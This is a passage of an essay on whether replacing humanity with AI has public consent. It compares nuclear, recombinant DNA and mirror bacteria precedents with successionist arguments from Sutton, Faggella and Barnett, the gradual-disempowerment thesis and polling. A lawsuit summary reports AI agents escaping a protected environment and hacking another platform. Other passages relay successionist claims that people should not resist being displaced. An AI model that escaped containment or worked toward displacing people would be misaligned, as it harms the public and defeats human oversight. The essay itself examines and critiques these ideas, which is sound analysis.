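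AI might resemble children more closely in how it is brought up. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested building a program like a child's mind and then educating it. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) revives the idea and argues that developers should build in human values from the start of training instead of correcting a finished model. They would present the training material in a carefully chosen order, as a kind of lived experience. The paper offers this as an idea to consider, without a worked-out method. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) suggests that people talk with current models as equals, so that later systems can learn a cooperative relationship from those conversations.

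In some ways developers have more control than parents. Zhang and colleagues could shift some of a model's values with a well-chosen prompt, and could change ones that were harder to shift by adjusting the model's internal settings. Parents can't change a teenager's values this way. A closer comparison might be dog breeding, which the philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses in a passage that a reader posted under Hanson's 2025 review. Breeders made dogs friendly by choosing which ones could breed. Boudry considers AI domesticated in the same sense, because people decide which systems to develop and release. That control would weaken if AI systems began designing their own successors, whereas parents expect to lose control when their children grow up.

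Parents also die whether or not they have children. A son who inherits a house at fifty has usually done nothing to cause his father's death. An AI that killed people to take their place would differ from an heir in the most important way. A well-made AI could avoid this by leaving people to live out their lives. However, *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* cites Totschnig's argument that humans and AI could end up at war even if both are well-disposed, because each is vulnerable to the other. Each side might strike first for fear that the other would. Parents and adult children seldom have reason to fear each other in this way.

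A well-made AI could therefore let people live out their lives, arrive gradually, and learn much of its culture from humans. People could also choose it, if developers gave them a real choice. It could not share human biology, and it would probably not need humans for long. But if it arrived gradually, by people's choice and without harming anyone, it would not have to replace humanity, because families who wanted children could keep having them. The succession of human generations is a good precedent for giving power to newcomers whose values may differ from ours, but a poor one for ending human generations, since each so far has been followed by another.

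### The four questions for parents and children

Parents made most of the decisions, one family at a time, and no one decided what the next generation as a whole would be like. Governments and churches had some influence through schools and marriage laws.

Many people could choose not to have children, but they couldn't stop others from having them. Old people could not avoid aging or eventually handing over power, and children had no say in being born.

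No one could undo a birth, but later generations could bring back values that earlier ones had given up. Hanson himself says in the debate with Grace that, after thousands of years of farming, rich societies have partly returned to forager values, such as democracy and a love of travel. Old people who regretted how the young lived could also keep voting and try to persuade them.

Because generations overlap, most people who lived to old age could see how their children turned out and say what they thought of them. Few lived to see their great-grandchildren grow up, but other people were always alive to see it.

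## The atomic bomb, recombinant DNA and mirror bacteria

Unlike the first farmers, the makers of the first atomic bomb were a few identifiable people who discussed whether their work might kill everyone on Earth before deciding whether to go ahead. Biologists later faced similar decisions about recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different species, and about mirror bacteria, which no one is known to have made.

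In this respect, all three cases resemble the development of advanced AI more than farming does. Advanced AI is also the work of a few organizations whose own staff have warned of the dangers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI with industrialization for its effects on work, but with nuclear technology for its risks, because failures in AI or nuclear technology could be irreversible and harm people worldwide.

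### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942, about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work on the theory of nuclear weapons for the Manhattan Project, the secret American program to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, realized that the bomb would be hotter than anything ever seen on Earth. He wondered whether the heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. That would release more heat and fuse more nitrogen, perhaps until the whole atmosphere had burned.

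Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. But the two men feared that Germany was building a bomb too. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they decided to continue while the physicists worked out how large the danger was.

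Hans Bethe, another member of the group, soon found that the reaction was extremely unlikely. In an interview reproduced in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalls that Teller and Oppenheimer quickly accepted this. But according to Physics Today, Bethe had to rely on theory because no one had yet measured how readily the relevant nuclei fuse.

Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, set out a fuller argument in a report dated August 1946. This was a year after the first test, and although Konopinski had worked on the problem during the war, it isn't clear that he used exactly the same argument then. The report's main idea is simple. Burning can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Most of the loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes through the surrounding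 air. The three physicists compared the two amounts:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

The reaction dies out if the safety factor stays above 1. Since they lacked measurements, the physicists deliberately made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, for instance about how often colliding nitrogen nuclei would react. Even so, the safety factor never fell below about 1.6, at which the air would lose 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. It came that low only at temperatures far beyond what the bombs of the time could produce in a large volume of air.

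The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread. But they called for more work, because their argument was complicated and had little experimental support. The report stayed secret until 1973. In 1979, two physicists at another American weapons laboratory published a more general calculation, in which they found that no bomb could ignite the Earth's air or oceans.

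### "Three in a million"

Few people outside the project knew about this worry until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about it in a Sunday newspaper magazine. She reported that Compton had decided to go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million, and that the calculations met this standard. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is one-ninth of Buck's figure.

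Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there had been no chance at all. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's remarks in her article closely match his 1956 memoir, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place and whether he ever set a threshold.

If he did, it was a great deal for one man to decide. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing all of them equals about 7,000 deaths on average. A government might accept that many deaths to end a world war. But many of the people at risk were children or lived in neutral countries, and no one had asked any of them. The figure of 7,000 also leaves out everyone who would never have been born.

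If Bethe was right, the test put no one at risk of a burning atmosphere, and in hindsight the scientists did not need the world's consent on that point. Outsiders could not know he was right, though. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the scientists with taking the danger seriously but objects that they checked it in secret, without outside review, when they had strong reasons to want the bomb to be safe.

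Ord is mainly concerned about mistakes in the calculations. Suppose there was a 1% chance that they contained a serious error and, if they did, a one in 1,000 chance that the air would ignite. Even if the calculations gave a risk of zero, the overall risk would be one in 100,000, which is more than three times the threshold in Buck's article.

American scientists made such an error in 1954, when they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that contained two forms of lithium. They wrongly assumed that one form would add nothing to the explosion, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they had predicted. Ord notes that they had spent longer on this calculation than on the earlier one and knew more about fusion by then. He thinks the wartime scientists could at least have had a second team work on the problem independently and a third look for the best arguments against proceeding. He also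 doubts that a single nation, let alone a few scientists, had the right to decide for humanity that the checking was thorough enough.

There is no good evidence that the scientists told President Roosevelt or his successor, Harry Truman, that the bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. Hitler did hear about a similar fear from his armaments minister, and joked about it. At the American test, the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether the atmosphere would ignite. When the flash came, James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

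### The people living downwind

The bomb exploded on a tower in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945, in a test called Trinity. It did not ignite the atmosphere, but it spread radioactive dust, as the scientists had known it would, though they were less sure where the dust would go.

According to the National Park Service's *Trinity Test Downwinders*, some ranchers lived 13 miles from the tower, and tens of thousands of people lived within 50 miles. The army did not warn them. People saw the explosion from up to 160 miles away, and the army told them that some ammunition had blown up by accident. Officials decided against an evacuation, partly because it might have made people suspicious. Residents learned what had happened only after the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.

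By then many had been eating and drinking the fallout for weeks. Rural families grew most of their own food, and many collected drinking water from their roofs. The scientists bought some of the burned cattle to study, but collected no data on what the fallout did to people, because they worried doing so might alarm the public.

This makes the harm hard to measure now. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019), infant death rates downwind fell steadily from 1940 to 1960 except in 1945, when they rose sharply, especially in the three months after the test. A rise in a single year could have other causes, but the timing is suspicious. A local health care provider reported the deaths in 1947, and radiation safety experts in the weapons program responded by misrepresenting the state's unpublished figures.

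In 1990 Congress created a fund for people who became ill after exposure to nuclear tests or uranium mining, but it left out people downwind of the Trinity test. Congress added them in 2025, about 80 years after the test. A documentary about these families, first released in 2023, probably helped, according to Kamerick (2026), in *'First We Bombed New Mexico' tells the story of Trinity Test downwinders*. Eligible victims in New Mexico can now receive $100,000, and swindlers are already trying to get the money, as Sisk (2026) reports in *Bad actors use bogus offers to go after payouts to families*.

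The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that it had awarded more than $1 billion since the expansion and approved over 14,000 of the more than 67,000 claims filed. These totals also cover uranium workers and other groups. The department calls the payments "compassionate," which avoids admitting fault, but one of its officials also called them partial restitution.

Many families downwind of Trinity campaigned for compensation for decades, so by Chwang's standard for retrospective endorsement, they did not consent after the fact. Some of the people exposed died before anyone offered them compensation. A successionist who cited Trinity as a change made without consent would be citing a case where the government now compensates people it exposed without asking.

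### Two attempts to widen the decision

Some of the scientists also objected to how few people were deciding. Roosevelt had reserved nuclear policy for a small committee, and the government had told the scientists to build the bomb and not discuss how to use it. The physicist Niels Bohr still persuaded Roosevelt that the United States should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, to avoid an arms race, but Winston Churchill rejected the idea.

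In June 1945 a committee of seven scientists in Chicago sent the government a secret report, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They described themselves as a small group of citizens who knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware." They predicted that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would start an arms race and that other countries might catch up within a few years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

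The committee suggested showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then use it against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved. Their approval would have been something like political authorization, although Japanese civilians would still have had no say. The government was not persuaded. Its scientific advisers, including Oppenheimer and Compton, replied that no demonstration was likely to end the war. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), neither these advisers nor the committee in charge of atomic policy seriously considered the proposals for international control.

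On July 17, the day after the Trinity test, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others signed *A Petition to the President of the United States*. Szilard (1945) wrote that Germany's defeat had ended the danger of a German atomic attack, and asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed peace terms and refused to surrender. Ord reports that the petition never reached Truman and that the general in charge of the project fired many of the signers. Two lists filed with the petition in the National Archives sort the signers into "Important" and "Not Important."

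Neither document asked the government to cancel the test or mentioned the ranchers near the tower. The scientists wanted more people to help decide how to use the bomb, but by the time they wrote, it existed or nearly did. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on moral grounds once it seemed clear that Germany would not get a bomb.

### The Asilomar conference

Thirty years later, biologists stopped before doing the experiments that worried them. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents into a bacterium related to those that live in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and Berg put the experiment off.

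In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins, and the other would have used genes from animal viruses. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, around 140 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center on the California coast to decide what to do next. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter rules for experiments that they estimated to be more dangerous. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory care, while high-risk ones required a sealed laboratory. Scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The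 participants agreed to keep postponing the riskiest experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous microbes.

Most of those present voted for the rules, though a few prominent biologists thought them unnecessary. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into detailed guidelines for research it funded. It began relaxing the guidelines a few years later because the feared accidents had not happened and many biologists had concluded that the fears were exaggerated.

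Critics, including Senator Edward Kennedy, objected that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. The organizers had limited the meeting mostly to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the altering of human genes. Many of the people who judged whether the experiments were safe enough also wanted to do them, much as at Los Alamos. But the biologists had told the public about a danger they could have kept to themselves, and they let journalists attend the meeting.

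Kennedy's complaint is stronger against the decision to resume the research than against the decision to pause it. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but not to wait while reading more about the operation. The scientists exposed no one to new bacteria by pausing, though they may have delayed useful medicines. Once they started again, people living near the laboratories had a better claim to be asked.

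Residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did get a say in recombinant DNA research. When Harvard University planned a laboratory for riskier experiments in 1976, the city council held public hearings and asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to suspend such work. A panel of residents, most of whom had no scientific training, spent months questioning experts. In early 1977 they recommended allowing the research with extra safeguards, and the council agreed. The panel shows that ordinary people can judge a technical risk without simply rejecting it. But the decision covered only Cambridge, and escaped bacteria could have spread beyond the city.

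### The call not to make mirror bacteria

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right gloves. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form throughout. No one knows how to make one yet, but chemists can make some mirror-image molecules.

Thirty-eight scientists warned in *Science* in December 2024 that no one should try to make a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror one. The viruses and other natural enemies that limit ordinary bacteria might not limit mirror bacteria either. In the worst case, mirror bacteria could spread through the environment and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists said they were uncertain about much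 of this, but thought the possible harm was too great to find out by experiment.

They recommended that funders not support work aimed at creating mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerges that it would be safe. They did not want to stop research on mirror-image molecules, which could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Some of the authors had hoped to make mirror cells, and one of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, gave up her work on making one.

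The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria thought one was probably at least ten years away, which left much more time for debate than Szilard had. Scientists and policy experts discussed the warning at meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But going into 2026, no treaty banned mirror bacteria, and preventing them still depended mostly on scientists and funders choosing not to pursue the work. Scientists disagreed about how early the work should stop, since some steps toward a mirror bacterium would also help with medicines. Some chemists thought the danger too distant to justify any new limits.

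### When restraint is cheap

No one obtained everyone's consent in any of these cases. But the biologists held back before acting, which counts against the claim that no one can stop a technology. The public has also come to expect more of a say. In 1945 scientists lost their jobs after asking the president to consider their views. By 1976 a senator was complaining that the public had been left out, and a city had set up a panel of residents. In 2024 scientists published their warning about mirror bacteria years before anyone could make them. Three cases are limited evidence of a trend, though, and some of the difference is due to the physicists working in secret during a war.

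A successionist could object that the biologists had little to lose. When Berg and his colleagues called for a pause, no one was selling products made with recombinant DNA. Genentech, the first company founded mainly to sell them, opened in 1976, after the pause had ended. In 1977 Congress considered laws to regulate the research, but many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed. Biologists also give up fairly little by not making mirror bacteria, because no company sells them and no army is known to want them.

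The bomb, by contrast, promised a great military advantage, and the government had spent about $2 billion on it. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for the money. Advanced AI is closer to the bomb in this way, since companies can earn a fortune from it and governments want it for their armies. The precedents of Asilomar and mirror bacteria therefore give only modest grounds for expecting AI developers to hold back voluntarily.

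The biologists did make sacrifices by holding back, however. A scientist who pauses an experiment may lose a discovery to a rival, and Adamala gave up a project she had worked on for years. The objection also concerns what people are likely to do, not what they owe others. The army had strong reasons to keep Trinity secret, but those reasons do not show that the families who drank from their cisterns had no right to a warning.

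### The four questions for the three cases

Roosevelt, Truman and a few advisers and generals decided to build and use the atomic bomb, while a handful of physicists judged the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. A scientist could leave the project, as Rotblat did, but the people downwind could not refuse because they did not know about the test. No one could gather up the fallout or make other countries forget that a bomb was possible, although governments later stopped testing in the open air and dismantled most of their warheads. Almost everyone in the world survived the test and could judge it afterwards, but no one could have done so if Teller's first fear had been correct.

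Scientists decided on the pause in recombinant DNA research and the first rules for it, and government agencies took over later. A researcher could refuse to do an experiment, but in most places people living near the lab could not stop one. Officials could tighten or loosen the rules as they learned more, though they might not have been able to recall a harmful microbe once it had spread. The public has been able to judge the results for half a century, and people with diabetes have used insulin made by genetically altered bacteria since 1982.

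Whether to make mirror bacteria is still undecided. A few dozen scientists proposed not making them, and funders and governments will determine whether that restraint lasts. Any laboratory can refuse to make them, but the public has no sure way to stop a laboratory in another country from doing so. Scientists can end the restraint at any time if new evidence shows that mirror bacteria would be safe, whereas a mirror bacterium that spread in the wild might be impossible to remove. As long as no one makes one, the people it would have put at risk will still be alive to decide whether the caution was worth it.

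## Replacement by AI: what is proposed and what the public has been asked

AI succession has not happened, so people can still object to it in advance, as biologists did with mirror bacteria. Hardly anyone is campaigning for mirror bacteria, but AI succession has supporters, some of whom think it will come whether or not anyone agrees.

### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton, who describes AI systems as humanity's offspring, won the 2024 Turing Award, often called the Nobel Prize of computing, for his work on machines that learn by trial and error. He explained his view of succession to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Richard Sutton*, an interview mostly about how machines learn. His argument has four steps:

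1. No government or organization speaks for all of humanity, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that power will inevitably pass either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented.

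The first step in Sutton's argument describes the same situation that foragers were in, since no one could organize a whole continent against farming. But biologists managed to pause their work on recombinant DNA without a world government. The fourth step is also open to doubt, because the cleverest people seldom rule their countries, and a government could forbid AI systems to own property or control weapons. Sutton could reply that such barriers would have to hold everywhere and forever, because a single failure would be enough to allow succession.

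Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, that doesn't make it acceptable, just as the certainty of death doesn't excuse murder. Sutton himself thinks succession could go well or badly, so people still have reason to care how and when it happens, and whether anyone asks them first.

He encourages people to think of it positively. In his account, the universe began as dust, which formed stars, whose planets gave rise to life, and life is now producing designed beings. He says we can choose whether to be proud of AI systems as our offspring or horrified by them. This is only a choice about how to feel. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes him as saying more bluntly that the machines may "displace us from existence" and that we should not resist.

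Patel accepted all four steps but did not find them reassuring. The Nazis were human too, he said, and we would worry about handing power to a future generation of Nazis even if they were our descendants. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls atomic bombs or nation states. He added that he is open to change because he thinks the current state of the world is pretty bad.

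Patel then pointed out that the Bolshevik Revolution was change, just as the Industrial Revolution was. A Russian in the early 1900s could have had good reasons to want the tsar gone and still have wanted to know what would come next before supporting a revolution. Patel's example also exposes a weakness in the precedent argument, which relies on changes that most people now regard as successes. If successionists also counted the Bolshevik Revolution as a precedent, they would have less reason to trust a change that no one had agreed to.

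Sutton's remark about influence resembles an argument that humanity can't lose control to AI because it never had control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly reachable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can have control over some things and not others. A nurse in Ohio has almost no say over nuclear weapons, but she can choose where to live and whether to change jobs. Sutton relies on this difference when he advises people to concentrate on their own goals and families, which they can control more easily than the universe. Some forms of succession would also take away people's control over their own lives.

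Near the end of the interview, Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he said any change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people," and called this a very important point.

This is hard to reconcile with his four steps. If succession is inevitable, people who would refuse it have no choice. Perhaps Sutton means that some people will volunteer to augment themselves while others carry on as before. But his fourth step implies that the others would lose their power to those more intelligent, and he did not explain how they could prevent this.

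### People who want a successor and people who would accept one

Others go further than Sutton and want AI to replace humanity because they think it would be better. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes meeting some of them at an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025. The organizer, Daniel Faggella, hopes for a "worthy successor," an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. He compares humanity to a torch that carries the flame of consciousness, and suggests that AI might carry that flame much further.

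The people there wanted different things. A biologist hoped to merge humans with AI, and expected only a select group to make it through the transformation. A researcher from a major AI company said it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI systems have learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, came to argue that AI should remain a tool. Faggella told Carson that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him, which suggests Faggella knows his plan would probably lose a public vote.

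Samuel writes that this is not a fringe view, and reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Attendance is weak evidence of belief, since Carson attended too. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* quotes the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who thinks that few people believe AI should replace us, but that those who do hold very influential positions. A small number of believers could matter a great deal if they work at the few companies able to build such a system.

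*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an essay on why the idea spreads, suggests that it relieves a tension for people who are building a technology they consider dangerous but want to think of themselves as heroes. They can do so if they believe the technology is humanity's rightful heir. The essay adds that many settle for less extreme justifications, such as that it is better for good people to build it first. This may explain part of the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is false.

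Accepting a successor is different from wanting one. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* supports trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were almost certain, but opposes choosing one over humanity even if it would be better. Barnett takes a third position, accepting a risk of violent disempowerment in exchange for faster progress.

These differences affect whose consent a person needs. A successor built as a last resort would take nothing from people who were about to die anyway. Barnett's approach exposes everyone to a risk, as Compton would have if he really accepted a small chance of igniting the atmosphere. Faggella most needs other people's consent, because he is aiming for an outcome that most of them would presumably refuse.

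### Barnett's line between force and trade

Barnett objects morally to an AI takeover mainly when AI systems seize power suddenly, by violent or unlawful means, against the wishes of human society. He objects far less if they gain power gradually, by obtaining legal rights and then trading and cooperating with people.

One reader asked Barnett about a case in between, in which AI systems legally bought up farmland and used it for something else until large numbers of people could no longer provide for themselves. Barnett replied that it would be bad if many people became destitute and died, and just as bad if humans caused it. He doesn't expect this to happen, because he thinks automation will create so much wealth that providing for everyone will be easy. People could live on investments, welfare payments, charity or help from relatives, and some would still find work where customers prefer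 a human, such as childcare.

The reader thought there would be far too few of those jobs. He also objected to a future in which more than nine in ten people depend on welfare or charity, because they would lose their bargaining power.

The farmland case shows why lawful trade does not guarantee the consent of everyone it affects. A field might earn $500 a year from wheat, while an AI company would pay $5,000 a year to cover it with solar panels. The farmer would willingly sell. If enough farmers do the same, the price of bread rises for a woman in the city who owns no land. She has no part in the sales and cannot stop them, just as a weaver could not stop the price of cloth from falling.

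Barnett's answer to this problem depends on wealth being as plentiful as he forecasts and on someone continuing to share it with people whose work is no longer needed. He may be right about the wealth, but a group of researchers has argued that the sharing could stop.

### How institutions could stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well largely because they needed people to function. AI could do the work people were needed for, which would give these institutions less reason to serve them. Duvenaud, who made the similar argument about why Western states treat their citizens well, co-wrote the paper.

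Companies pay people to work, and people use their wages to buy what they want. The paper includes a simplified model in which wages first rise as AI takes over some tasks, then collapse before it takes over all of them. As people's share of income shrinks, companies have less reason to make things for them. Some necessities might become too expensive while entertainment becomes very cheap.

Governments need people to pay taxes and to staff offices, police forces and armies. A government that taxes wages has a reason to educate its workers, and one that relies on soldiers has to worry that they may refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did the policing, governments would have less reason to educate workers or to worry about such a refusal. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their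 citizens.

Cultures have also depended on people to spread their ideas. A belief that ruined the communities that held it usually disappeared with them. If AI systems wrote and read much of what circulated, a harmful idea could keep spreading without benefiting humans.

A government might try to correct the economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would relieve poverty but leave citizens dependent on a government that no longer depended on them. If the government later cut the payments, people could not strike, because they would have no jobs.

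All of this could happen without a plot by AI systems, with each one doing exactly what its users asked. A general might automate an army because a rival country had done so. People who avoided AI would find it harder to take part in work and culture, much as students lost touch with their friends when they alone quit TikTok.

In a mild outcome, human culture might flourish but have little influence, which the paper compares to the situation of many Indigenous peoples in North America today. In a severe one, people could lose their basic freedoms or the ability to meet their needs. Barnett's "peaceful disempowerment," which he compares to the decline of the aristocracy, is close to the mild outcome.

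Institutions might not abandon people so readily. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one, and spends much of the oil money on its citizens. But Norway still needs Norwegians to run it, so it doesn't show how a government would behave if it needed almost no one.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this theory and a similar one, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled while companies and governments still needed many workers, the workers would keep much of their bargaining power. Voters could also act before they lost their influence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving them some warning by measuring, for example, how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

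### What polls have asked

Greenblatt asked Barnett whether he would change his mind if a randomly chosen panel of citizens were opposed. Pollsters have asked large samples of Americans related questions, but poll respondents, unlike the panel in Cambridge, don't spend weeks hearing from experts.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), one of the most detailed surveys, questioned 2,000 American adults in the fall of 2025 and has a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. It described "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks. It told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

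In the Future of Life Institute's survey *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), about 64% of respondents said that no one should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that no one should ever develop it, including 30% who said "never." Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so it has an interest in this result. In the same survey, however, 67% called solving major scientific problems a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

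The survey had no question about whether people would agree to be replaced. Its closest question was whether various risks were good or bad reasons not to develop superhuman AI. About 65% said that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to, and 66% said the same about human extinction.

Surprisingly, 23% of respondents called extinction a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Some may have meant this, perhaps because they considered extinction unlikely. Others may have misread the question and chosen "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. If so, the survey understates how many people count extinction as a reason against developing it.

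More recent polls also show that many Americans want AI to slow down. In February 2026, 63% said it was advancing too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right and 2% said it was too slow (Pew Research Center, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026). A later poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC found that 64% thought it was moving too fast (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). In another survey, the figure was lower, at half of voters (Gold, *The public wants a say in AI development*, 2026).

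When Gallup asked Americans to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing it as fast as possible with fewer rules. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI might threaten human survival.

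Opinion on a ban is harder to interpret. In September 2026, 68% of voters supported a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause AI development until safeguards are in place and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that a month later, over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

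CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI development without stopping it. AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that a majority preferred measures for the safe use of AI to either banning it outright or leaving companies unrestricted. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 49.5% disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits.

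These results are compatible, because a person can want better medical software and also want companies to stop short of superintelligence. Answers also depend on the choices offered. A voter who likes the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill but has no opinion on superintelligence might still say yes to the whole bill, and might choose safety measures if a pollster offered them as a middle option.

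Poll respondents also give up nothing by answering, as with the students who wished Instagram did not exist. But the lack of approval matters more to the question of consent than the exact level of opposition. To show that Americans have consented even to superhuman AI, a successionist would need far more than 5% of them to be eager for it. Most of the people succession would affect live outside the United States, and they might answer differently.

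### A statement, two lawsuits and an elected board

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in." The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and the right. The institute complained in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent."

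Under this statement, even a superintelligence that scientists considered perfectly safe would need public buy-in. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria asked only for strong evidence of safety. The statement does not define "buy-in," which could mean anything from a favorable poll to a vote in every country.

In November 2026 four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or releasing new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the groups accuse the companies of breaking a California law on unfair competition by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems. They object that no other industry may treat its own development of unsafe products "as inevitable," which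 is how Sutton describes succession.

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a protected environment at OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform. But the legal case rests on harm, not consent. If it succeeds, a judge will stop the companies on behalf of people who did not elect the groups that sued.

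Two months earlier, four subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business for the opposite reason. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow progress, harming paying customers (Tanaka, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). The two lawsuits show that some people going to court is weak evidence of what the public wants.

An election would be a better test. In a 2016 New Yorker profile, Sam Altman of OpenAI said the company was planning a way for people across much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board. He said that if he weren't involved, he would wonder why these people got to decide what happened to him. OpenAI never held the election. Organizing one would have been difficult, and the board would have needed the power to overrule the company. But Altman had recognized that the people his company might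 affect had a reason to want a vote.

### Whether elected governments have already agreed

A successionist might answer that the public already has a vote. Elected legislatures make the laws that AI companies work under, and could restrict the companies at any time. Americans elected Donald Trump, who favors rapid AI development and has encouraged the companies to police themselves. In November 2026 they gave control of Congress to the Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI. Democracies do not normally hold a referendum on each new technology, and a person who loses an election still has to accept the result.

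This is a good reply to anyone who thinks AI companies need each person's permission to release a better chatbot, but it is a much weaker defense of succession. Congress has not approved the replacement of humanity, and has so far only declined to regulate AI. When it passed the Telecommunications Act, it at least voted on something connected to the internet's future.

Voters also have to choose between parties that differ on many other issues, so someone who voted for lower taxes did not necessarily agree to let AI replace humanity. Fortune reports that Americans have little confidence in either party to manage AI. People in other countries, such as Kenya and Brazil, would also be affected but cannot vote in American elections.

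Elections also authorize a government partly because voters can change their minds and remove the people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people still vote but AI systems write and carry out the laws. Such a government would have little justification for still claiming the voters' approval, even if it had won it at the start.

### The four questions for each form of succession

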